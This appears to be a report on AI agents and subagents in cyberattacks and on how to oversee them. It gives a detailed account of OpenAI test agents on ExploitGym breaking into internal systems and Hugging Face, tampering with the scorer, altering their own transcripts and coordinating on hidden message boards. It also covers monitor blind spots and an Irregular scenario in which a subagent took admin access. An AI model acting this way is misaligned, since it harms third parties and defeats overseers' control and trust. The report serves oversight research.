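Amazon's security researchers documented an attacker who gave Cairn's agents a list of university addresses and a one-line goal. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), the agents spent about 16 hours on one server without success, then more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations. They finally found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get in. The operator then stepped in for one session, giving the agents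 a route into a second university's network and directing them to other machines there.

Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a study of 25 operations against at least 19 organisations by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 reports that the attackers gained access to or took data from 10 of the organisations, and that one operator or a small team probably ran all the operations. People did some of the preparation. For example, one task came with network addresses and shared passwords that somebody had already collected. Unit 42 concluded that AI had raised the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity, because the agents mostly exploited weak passwords and familiar flaws.

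### Which gains the evidence shows

All these cases show breadth, most clearly the criminal campaign. The number of successful break-ins an attacker can expect is roughly

$$E = \frac{p\,m\,H}{T}$$

where $m$ is the number of targets under attack at once, $T$ the hours spent on each, $H$ the length of the campaign in hours and $p$ the chance of success per target. Breadth raises $m$, speed lowers $T$, and depth raises $p$ on targets where one agent would almost always fail.

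The October campaign had lasted about three weeks, or roughly 500 hours, when Reuters counted 1,200 targets. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, about 55 targets were under attack at any moment. The number was lower if the agents gave up on hard targets early, but the 100 successes alone would need four or five attacks running at once. One person could not closely supervise that many, so the agents clearly let the operator attack more targets at once.

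But an operator could achieve this breadth without delegation. The targets were separate companies, so an operator could launch an independent run for each one in parallel. A single agent can also cover many targets in sequence. Unit 42 recovered a session from May 2026 in which one agent listed 84 servers running a particular program, checked them for a known flaw and identified one vulnerable server.

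Earlier cases with no reported subagents were similar in scale to some of the multi-agent cases, as the table shows. Semafor describes the extortion case in *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025), and Trend Micro describes the attacks in Mexico.

| Case | Agents reported | Targets | How far the attackers got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Groups of orchestrators and subagents | About 30 | Into a small number |
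| Taiwan, July 2026 | Up to eight subagents at once | One government's connected systems | 85 accounts and over 2,500 records |
| Criminal campaign, autumn 2026 | Many, number unknown | Over 1,200 sites | Into over 100 companies, some only at the edge |
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | One hacker's use of Claude Code; no subagents mentioned | At least 17 companies | Into networks, with decisions on which data to take |
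| Mexican government, December 2025 to January 2026 | "The AI agent", number unclear | Six government bodies | Past the first point of entry, with data stolen in some cases |

Attackers may have used subagents even if a news report doesn't mention any, so the table can't show that single agents do as well as agents that delegate. But the lack of reported subagents does mean that the scale of an attack is poor evidence of delegation.

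These campaigns were faster than a few people working by hand, but a single agent also works faster than a person and doesn't need sleep. The speed therefore shows the effect of automation. To credit subagents, an evaluator would have to know how long one agent would have taken to carry out the same attack. Individual break-ins weren't especially fast, since the typical successful one in the October campaign took most of a day.

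*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb from the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that four agents finish a problem in half the time one would take, and so cost twice as much. Under this rule, an attacker with a fixed number of agents and plenty of similar targets does better to assign one agent to each target. Putting four agents on each target divides $m$ by four and halves $T$, so $E$ halves unless the extra agents double the chance of success. Groups make more sense against a single valuable target whose defenders might react, and the Taiwan attackers apparently used them this way. Anderson similarly argues that working in parallel lets an attacker do more before the defenders respond. This is plausible, but none of these investigations measured the effect.

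The best evidence of depth comes from attacks that continued after the obvious routes failed. Amazon's account of the new flaw is one example. In the October campaign, the agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and spent hours finding a way in through one of those. This impressed Fagerland, who had assumed that such agents would need some supervision. In Taiwan, the agents moved from one portal to many connected systems.

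All three examples show capable and persistent agents, but one agent with a large token budget and good notes might have found the same routes. However, according to Anderson, current models rarely connect findings from different fields unprompted, so one agent's suggestion could lead another to a combination of flaws it would have missed. Nobody has yet identified a step in these intrusions where that happened. Breadth is therefore the only gain that the cases establish, and much of it would be available without subagents.

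### What a single-agent comparison would add

Without a comparison, nobody can tell whether one agent with the same number of tokens would have broken into the medical imaging program or compromised 85 accounts in Taiwan. It is also unclear whether the subagents interfered with each other.

Some targets probably received more agents than others, but comparing success rates between them using the attackers' own logs would be misleading, because attackers concentrate their effort on difficult targets. In the operations that Unit 42 studied, attackers appear to have switched to a stronger model for repeat attempts on organisations that had resisted earlier ones. The count of agents per service in *CTFExplorer* is misleading in the same way.

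The known cases are also an unusual sample. NorForge and Amazon could watch the attackers because they had left their panels open, so the sample probably leaves out careful operators. Fagerland saw no obvious state activity on the panels he found and assumed that states know how to secure theirs, but Amazon later found an open panel that it tied to a Chinese-nexus actor. Published cases may therefore understate what the best attackers do with subagents. They also focus on successful break-ins, which makes the agents look more reliable than they are.

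Investigators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many agents and tokens were used on each target, including targets the agents failed to breach. Dream's archive may be detailed enough to reconstruct which subagent made each advance and whether it relied on another's findings. A laboratory could then build a copy of the network, give a single agent the same starting point and token budget, and measure how often it gets as far.

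## Unplanned delegation during tests: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it or to work together. OpenAI and METR published separate accounts in August. METR wrote its account with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Its investigators, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts and the messages the agents had sent each other. The two accounts show in unusual detail how agents can divide up work without anyone intending it.

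### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a set of 898 tasks based on real software flaws. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine used in Chromium-based browsers and 193 from the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives a vulnerable program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn the flaw into an attack that runs unauthorised code, and prove its success by retrieving a flag.

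Some flaws can be triggered but can't be developed into a working attack. Wang and colleagues don't have a working solution for every task, and they acknowledge that some may be impossible. The best model they tested, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks with a limit of two hours each. Across all their experiments, including longer runs, models solved 239.

A flag counts as a success only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw, which a second agent judges by reading the transcript. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 of them through the intended flaw. In a few runs, well before the July attack, an agent decided that its assigned flaw was unexploitable and looked for another way in.

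In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). METR cites an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because an unsolved task may just be hard, and an impossible task can appear solved if the agent gets the flag by another route and no judge checks how. METR believes OpenAI did not run the judge, which might explain part of the gap.

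These 198 tasks dominated the agents' conversations. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were from the unsolved set. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Working time may also be part of the reason, because an agent stuck on a hard task works for longer and so has more time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with higher reasoning effort joined more often. The published figures don't separate the effect of longer working time from the effect of an impossible task.

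The scoring also gives an agent that rightly stops early on an impossible task the same zero as one that works on it for hours. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early after judging a flaw unexploitable. It averaged 14 minutes per task, compared with 102 for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had trained the main model in the incident, an internal research model, to be highly persistent.

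### From the first notes to containment

The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran so that agents could install tools without internet access. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. On 12 May another agent needed a missing protein database file and left a note there asking others to upload it. By the next day, more agents had found such notes and started adding their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

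By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, partly with information from the board. OpenAI says an internal team noticed both the messages and some disallowed internet access around that time.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. The next day a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Heavy activity continued for another week, until it knocked the store offline late on 4 July.

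That outage led OpenAI to discover the administrator-level intrusion. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and closed the routes it knew about. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood the message board's significance. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents.

On 8 July some of the agents set up a new message board. At about 23:00 UTC an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on another board, which became the main one. One newcomer's reasoning began "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". METR found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board within three hours of the request for help.

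Events then moved quickly:

- **9 July.** Agents took over a test environment that another organisation was renting from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet.
- **10 July.** An agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- **11 July.** Early in the morning, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files, and hundreds of other agents joined in. In the afternoon a different agent ran its own commands on a production server.
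- **12–13 July.** Agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems. By the end they had run code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

About 1,200 agents had used the main board by the end of 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran the internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

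At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs but doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

OpenAI made the connection only after a new alert on 19 July. By then, agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, it told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved, disabled the parts of the store that held the messages and blocked the evaluation from running again.

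### How the agents divided the work

OpenAI had started all of these agents, so none had launched the others. An agent on the board could ask for help or hand out work, but it had no formal authority. The agents therefore began by coordinating as peers, and delegation developed within the group.

A handover between two agents was an important early step. About ten hours after the main board opened, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects so that the newcomer could take over. The newcomer learned from the file that one part of the investigation was already complete, so it skipped that part. It later became the main coordinator on the board.

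By then the group had worked out how to generate a valid flag for any task, but the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed a judge would check how they obtained their flags. The coordinator therefore assigned agents to look for ways to replace the programs under test with easier versions or to interfere with the grading. Other agents worked on altering the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations, apparently tests, in about 7% of the transcripts.

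The coordinator divided some of this work carefully. In one early project, it had detected that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. It listed the components it would examine itself, suggested others to a second agent, and told a third which areas to avoid because they were already taken.

METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The share fell from nearer 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over during the attack on Hugging Face. Recipients often passed work on. In one project, the coordinator put an agent in charge of learning how the scorer worked, which included recruiting volunteers for experiments. When a later owner of the project found a promising one, about a dozen others offered it code and advice.

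METR also picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The figure doesn't show how much of the work those agents completed, or whether they would have done it anyway.

Orders seem to have mattered less in the attack itself. METR used AI agents to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications closely.

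| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

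Only a quarter of the agents that joined the attack cited an assignment or a division of labour. Most joined because they had read about a breakthrough and thought it might help them. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% joined, some after noting that the attack was outside their task. Agents then specialised in different parts of Hugging Face's systems, and several acted as coordinators.

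The agents also invented rules for managing shared resources. An agent could "own" a file, ask others to hold off on a step, or veto a proposal. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate with a backup announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file. The owner later thanked it. Another time, an agent planned to email a real researcher to ask for access to a private dataset. It asked on the board first, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

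But the rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent. Another found that somebody had changed a shared repository after it had asked them to hold off. The board had no way to verify who had written a message, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. At least 19 agents then adopted cryptographic signatures, but METR found one that apparently trusted a signed message without checking it.

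### Agents that risked their own runs

Some of the experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. Early on 9 July, an agent reported that its container, the isolated environment it worked in, had crashed and restarted. Others tried to find out whether they could cause a restart on purpose, since it might load an easier version of their target program. One agent urged another, which had little budget left, to back up its work and try. That agent announced its plan and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, the others were warning against repeating the test.

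The coordinator later made this systematic by assigning long-running agents to recruit agents that were near the end of their budgets. One recruit promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. The recruiter told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others, and added "please honor commit". The recruit decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it did.

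These agents didn't necessarily think they were giving up much, because they believed that once the flag had appeared in their transcript, the judge would disqualify them whatever they did next. One had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." An agent with more to lose could be more cautious. The one that had proposed an early series of experiments on the scorer cancelled its own shortly before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its task too high.

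Their belief was wrong. There was no judge, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. Some of the volunteers therefore gave up runs that could still have passed.

### What coordination added

METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest example is the experiments on the scorer. An agent shuts down when it submits its answer, so it can't observe what the scorer does next. Several agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had shut down, and one such experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A single agent couldn't have done this even with a larger token budget, because another agent must still be running to use the result. In the previous section's terms, this is a gain in depth, though it concerned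 the test's scorer and not Hugging Face.

The evidence about the break-in is weaker. One agent found the first working credentials and the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent achieved the next major step. Hundreds of others repeated or extended these discoveries. OpenAI attributes the main chain of compromise to "an instance" of its internal model in one passage, but to several agents in its timeline. If one agent was responsible for most of the chain, it might have completed much of the break-in alone, and the others mainly added speed and breadth.

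By 13 July the group had also failed at its central aim, which was to find a general way to get past the scorer. METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents' false belief about the judge suggests that the distraction was serious. Within hours they had a method that would have passed every task, but they then spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist and warned newcomers not to look at the flags.

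The agents spread other mistakes through the board too. One agent used the interval between two waves of container restarts to predict a third and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no restarts came when it expected them. The agents mostly ran the same model, which may have made such errors harder for them to notice.

No comparison with isolated agents establishes how much the group gained. The tens of thousands of agents launched in the same experiments are a poor comparison group, because those that joined the board were mostly stuck on unsolved tasks. Outsiders also can't calculate success per token, because OpenAI withheld the agents' budgets from the published version of METR's report.

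The terms of METR's investigation are open to criticism on similar grounds. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The terms excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. In the report, Cotra and her colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced how they handled drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

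The evidence of coordination is also weaker because the investigators had too much text to read themselves and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warns that these agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the transcripts they read and may have made the group seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the accounts of what the group achieved.

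### Whether this was an outlier

OpenAI believes the behaviour came from training, where agents' habit of collaborating through its official subagent tool carried over to situations where the tool was off. In the rare cases it found in past training runs, an agent typically left a note in a shared service as a memory aid or a test, and another agent found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then reinforced the cooperation. In one run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

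OpenAI's report also supports a simpler explanation. The internal model was in training while the first message board existed, so it may have learned to use such boards directly from it. If so, removing such episodes from training might be enough to prevent a recurrence. If the habit came from the official tool instead, any developer's model that learns to work with subagents might look for collaborators wherever it can find them. Training a similar model without the tool would help distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

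OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. The first two conditions are common in cyber evaluations, because hard benchmarks often contain faulty tasks and evaluators often give agents large budgets. The agents repeatedly created the third condition themselves. They built a message board in May, and after OpenAI erased the messages in July, they had at least two new boards within three days. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had generally tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

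Some evidence also supports OpenAI's view. Communication between agents in separate runs was rare in training overall, and the models in the incident ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its product instructions and scaffold could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less frequent. The July attack may therefore have been exceptionally large, although agents also found one another across separate runs on other occasions.

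Another company's model has done something similar. The UK's AISI reported in August 2026 that agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across separate test runs. OpenAI's training can't explain that case, so evaluators should not assume the problem is limited to one developer. The Mythos 5 case also occurred at a government institute, which suggests that the risk isn't confined to OpenAI's research environment.

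### How shared work invalidates a score

A benchmark such as ExploitGym is supposed to measure how often one agent solves a task alone. Suppose ten agents attempt the same task and each has an independent 10% chance of solving it. If the first to succeed posts its solution and the others copy it, every agent succeeds whenever any of them does, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-0.1)^{10} \approx 65\%$$

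On average, the evaluator would report a 65% success rate for a model that succeeds in only 10% of runs when working alone. The ten runs would also succeed or fail together, so they would count as one observation, and the usual margin of error would be far too small.

Sharing can also lower a score. In July, agents spent their budgets on the attack or on other agents' projects instead of their own tasks, and some ended their runs in experiments. An evaluator who finds a shared channel afterwards may not know whether it raised or lowered the result, and so can't correct for it. The affected runs don't give a valid single-agent score, so the evaluator has to repeat them without the channel.

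The problem matters even if only a small share of agents took part, because those agents were concentrated on the hardest tasks, where a first success would be the strongest sign that a model had become more dangerous. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the main board were at most 6% of them and might barely have changed the average score.

Running the tests at different times doesn't guarantee independence either. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Evaluators therefore need to reset shared services between batches, as well as the agents' own containers.

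The evaluator could instead treat all the connected agents as one group and report what the group achieved with its total token budget. This would be a valid result about peer coordination, but it can't be compared with a single-agent score or with a threshold based on single-agent scores.

A message board shared between runs is a reason to stop an evaluation, even if the agents have attacked nothing, because evaluators can no longer trust the results. Responders therefore had grounds to stop the run when they found the board on 27 June.

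## Overseeing agents that launch other agents

Ending a run is simple when one agent is working, because there is one transcript to read and one process to stop. Delegation multiplies both. If each agent launches $b$ others, down to a depth of $d$ layers below the orchestrator, the total number of agents is

$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1}-1}{b-1}$$

If agents launch eight subagents each, down to three layers below the orchestrator, there are 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 agents in total. A person who asked for one audit of the booking program would be supervising all of them, including 512 that are three handovers away from the orchestrator.

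The supervisor of such a group faces five problems. The table gives the main remedy for each and the best evidence so far.

| Gap in oversight | Main remedy | Evidence about the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: one subagent's work can look harmless | Review the group's records together | Earlier detection in a test on simulated traffic |
| Authority: permissions can pass down unchanged | Narrower permissions for each subagent | An agent got past them in a simulated company |
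| Responsibility: records may not show who ordered an action | Records that link every agent to its parent and user | A recommendation, with no test results |
| Volume: people can't read all the transcripts | Smaller groups, and AI review | AI reviewers made many mistakes in a real investigation |
| Stopping: subagents may outlive their parent | A stop that reaches every descendant | Mathematical models, and tools still in development |

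### Purpose: each part can look harmless

An orchestrator normally gives each subagent a narrow job, so a narrow job isn't suspicious in itself. In the audit, one subagent might list the servers that the booking program uses, a second might check their software versions, and a third might test whether old passwords still work. The same jobs could be part of a break-in. A reviewer who reads only one subagent's transcript can't tell whether it came from an audit or a break-in, because that depends on what the orchestrator will do with the results and whether the owner has agreed to it.

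*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares this reviewer to one who judges each message in a conversation separately. The whole conversation may reveal a harmful request that no single message does, and dividing the work among subagents can hide a harmful request in the same way. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring agents one at a time fails when someone splits up a harmful task. He adds that, as far as he knows, all current protocols monitor agents this way.

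The obvious remedy is to review the group's records together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* suggests watching the orchestrator's transcript, since it contains every request the orchestrator sent. This isn't enough when subagents launch their own agents. In the 585-agent audit, the top transcript contains only 8 of the 584 briefings, and the rest are in the transcripts of the 72 subagents that launched agents. A reviewer who reads the briefings in those 73 transcripts can see how the agents divided the job without opening the other 512. But a briefing shows only what one agent asked another to do, so the reviewer still has to check what some of those 512 agents did.

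Some evidence suggests that joint review helps. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on simulated traffic, a monitor that combined evidence from many transcripts caught misuse split across them about 30% earlier than one that scored each transcript separately. This advantage shrank as innocent traffic grew. The monitor had no record of which transcripts belonged together. A company that runs both the orchestrator and its subagents can look this up, so it should find such misuse easier to detect. The tests treated competition puzzles as the forbidden activity, so detection rates for real intrusions could be quite different.

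Joint review covers only one company's own systems. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that cooperating agents may belong to different parties, each with its own safety checks. A company that supplies only the subagents cannot read the orchestrator's transcript. It may still find enough evidence in its own records to identify a campaign. Brown and colleagues note that Anthropic identified the GTG-1002 campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

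### Authority: permissions can pass down, or grow

The easiest way to equip a subagent is to give it the orchestrator's tools and credentials. In the audit, the subagent reading the login code only needs to open three folders, but the orchestrator's credentials might also let it edit the payment code.

The shared login to OpenAI's package store was a similar weakness, because a flaw in the store let agents use the login to gain administrator access. OpenAI removed the login from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

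Written instructions are an even weaker limit. Suppose the maintainers declare the live payment server off limits, and each agent has a 95% chance of passing this rule on to each subagent it briefs. After three handovers, the rule reaches a given agent with probability $0.95^3$, or 86%, so about 73 of the 512 agents in the bottom layer would not receive it. Software that blocks connections to the server works even if the briefings omit the rule.

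An orchestrator can also push a subagent to take access that neither of them has. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes a simulated company in which a lead agent answered staff questions by assigning research to an analyst subagent. The analyst had an ordinary login to the company wiki. A user asked when the chief executive would step down and who would take over, but the answer was only in a restricted report. The analyst reported that it was locked out and apologised.

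The lead agent refused to accept the answer. The messages that Irregular recorded across several runs included "Use EVERY trick, EVERY exploit, EVERY vulnerability! This is a DIRECT ORDER!" The analyst then found a weakness in the wiki, gave itself administrator access and returned the restricted information.

A subagent exceeded its permissions after a delegating agent pressed it to, but it is less clear how much the pressure mattered. Irregular had instructed the lead to be ruthless about requirements and to have subagents work creatively around obstacles, and had told it, "Do not take no for an answer!" The analyst's own instructions also required it to complete its tasks fully. Neither set of instructions mentioned security. Irregular doesn't report a comparison in which the analyst worked alone or the lead had milder instructions. In another Irregular scenario, a single agent ordered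 not to accept errors used an administrator password it had found to switch off a security program, so this kind of behaviour doesn't require a delegating agent.

It is also not known how often this happens. Irregular gives neither the number of runs nor the names of the models. Its online summary says offensive behaviour appeared in "a meaningful fraction of runs" and mentions one case of an agent persuading another to act, but the full report says there were several such cases.

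The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving each subagent its own credential, limited to what its task needs. The credential should expire when the task ends, and the subagent should be unable to expand its permissions or pass it on. Subagents should also be allowed to fail a task. Irregular advises developers to set explicit stop conditions around authorisation, security controls and sensitive data, so that "access denied" is an acceptable final answer. It warns that telling a model to behave well isn't foolproof, which suggests that software outside the model should enforce the conditions where possible.

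Narrow permissions can fail if the systems that enforce them have flaws. According to Irregular, the agents in its simulated company already had least privilege, but the analyst got around it through a flaw in the wiki. After its own incident, OpenAI began requiring high-risk model code to run in isolated virtual machines behind two separate sets of network restrictions, so that one failure should not give access to everything. Its security teams had begun testing such defences by August 2026, but OpenAI had not published results.

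Codex also has an optional check in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Because the tests used records of past actions, they can't show what a persistent agent would have tried next if the reviewer had blocked it.

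### Responsibility: records may not show who ordered what

Suppose a security team finds that someone has opened customer records on the booking program's server. In the 585-agent audit, a subagent in the bottom layer might have opened them, acting on a briefing from an agent that had loosely interpreted its own briefing from another agent. If the agents all share a login, the server's log shows the login but not which agent used it.

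Even investigators with full access can struggle to work out which agent did what. The word PHASEONE appeared often on the message board that OpenAI's agents built, and METR's investigators thought it meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was a name agents had chosen for themselves, and that it usually referred to the main coordinator.

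The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An ordinary company investigating a smaller incident would probably not have the agents' complete reasoning, nine of the developer's researchers to question and free use of a leading model.

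Agents may also act on approvals that nobody gave. In another of Irregular's scenarios, a malicious user asked for a social media post containing a password and claimed that management had approved it. A reviewing agent at first refused. In most runs it kept refusing, but in one it gave in after the agent that had written the post repeated the claim and argued that the decision was not theirs to make. The reviewer had no record of approvals to consult, so its decision depended on how convincing it found the other agent.

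Responsibility can also get lost when a rule applies to the whole group but each agent checks only itself. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a lack of monitoring for limits that span several agents. Suppose the maintainers of a test server allow 100 failed logins an hour. If 64 subagents each make 100 failed attempts in an hour, the server receives 6,400, even though no single agent's transcript shows a violation.

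To close this gap, the platform has to give each agent an identity and record it with every action the agent takes, along with the agent's parent, the user who made the original request, the task and the permissions in force. An entry for the audit might show that subagent 2.5.1, launched by subagent 2.5 and working for a maintainer named Dana, could read the payment code until three o'clock. Anyone who found a suspicious action could then trace it back to Dana's request and find everything else that request set off. The platform should store these records where agents can't write to them, because some of OpenAI's agents altered entries in their own transcripts.

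Governments and researchers have begun to ask for agents to have traceable identities. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which includes "traceable identity" among its ten principles, along with least privilege and auditability. The principle gives developers a goal, but it isn't evidence that a given identity system would work against agents that look for ways around it. Agents from different companies would also need identities that each company accepts, or the trail would end wherever work passes from one company to another.

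A record of parents also shows only what launched an agent, not what influenced it. In July, OpenAI's evaluation software had launched all the agents, so such a record would have traced every action to the same evaluation and missed the coordinator handing out work. The platform therefore has to record messages between agents as well as launches, including messages sent through unintended channels.

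### Volume: people can't read it all

METR and Redwood's three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts to examine. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens each. Even a transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At 50 hours each, the whole set would take more than 30 working years.

The review used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of a model), which OpenAI supplied free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits were spent on the message board. At the same rate, a similar review of the 585-agent audit would cost about $180,000, slightly more than the model use for the whole Bun port cost.

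METR calls these analysis agents "often-unreliable". One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent that wrote this up did not make clear that the change was malicious. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the concern, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

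The analysis agents often managed large nested trees of subagents, and they produced well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators spot-checked what they could but had to accept much of it, like an orchestrator that receives conclusions without the steps behind them. They couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, had deliberately misled them, though they found no specific case of it lying. METR believes that a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

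Limiting the size of the group reduces the problem directly. If each agent in the example launches four others instead of eight, the total falls from 585 to 85. Removing the bottom layer instead reduces it to 73. Limiting how many agents run at once doesn't limit the total, since a system that runs three at a time can still run hundreds in a day. Spending limits also have to cover the whole group, because an allowance of $5 per agent lets the 585 agents spend $2,925. OpenAI reports no test of how much safer Codex's default depth limit makes a group. Tight limits also sacrifice some of the benefits of delegation, so a company will be tempted to relax them for its hardest tasks.

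Random checks can easily miss misbehavior when few agents misbehave. If 5 of the 585 agents misbehave and a reviewer reads 30 random transcripts, the chance of seeing at least one of the 5 is about 23%. It is better to start with the agents that launched others, as described above, and any that asked for extra permissions or encountered a security error.

An automated monitor can read every transcript, but the number of false alarms grows with the number of agents. The standard monitor that Brown and colleagues used caught essentially all attacks contained in a single transcript, while falsely flagging one in every 20 harmless sessions. At that rate, a harmless audit with 585 agents would set off about 29 false alarms. Grouping the alarms by parent agent would help, because a reviewer could then dismiss several with one explanation.

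Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions to cover training and evaluation of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this judgement about its own system already knowing the outcome. OpenAI describes monitoring reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity, but doesn't mention combining the transcripts of related agents, so it is uncertain how well the monitors would detect a harmful task whose parts all look harmless.

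Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so Anderson recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family. METR's analysis agents did not meet this recommendation for the transcripts from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Stopping: the subagents may carry on

If a subagent runs as a separate process, ending the orchestrator may not end the subagent. It may continue with its last assignment and have nowhere to send the result. In July, the attack on Hugging Face similarly continued after its main coordinators had stopped, although they hadn't launched the other agents.

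Even ending every agent may leave parts of their work running. In June, OpenAI's agents created administrator accounts and installed add-on programs in the package store, and these didn't depend on any one agent to keep working. To stop everything, the platform first blocks new launches, because otherwise an agent in the bottom layer could start another just after the software had listed which ones to end. It then revokes the group's credentials, ends every descendant, and searches for accounts, programs and scheduled jobs that the agents left behind.

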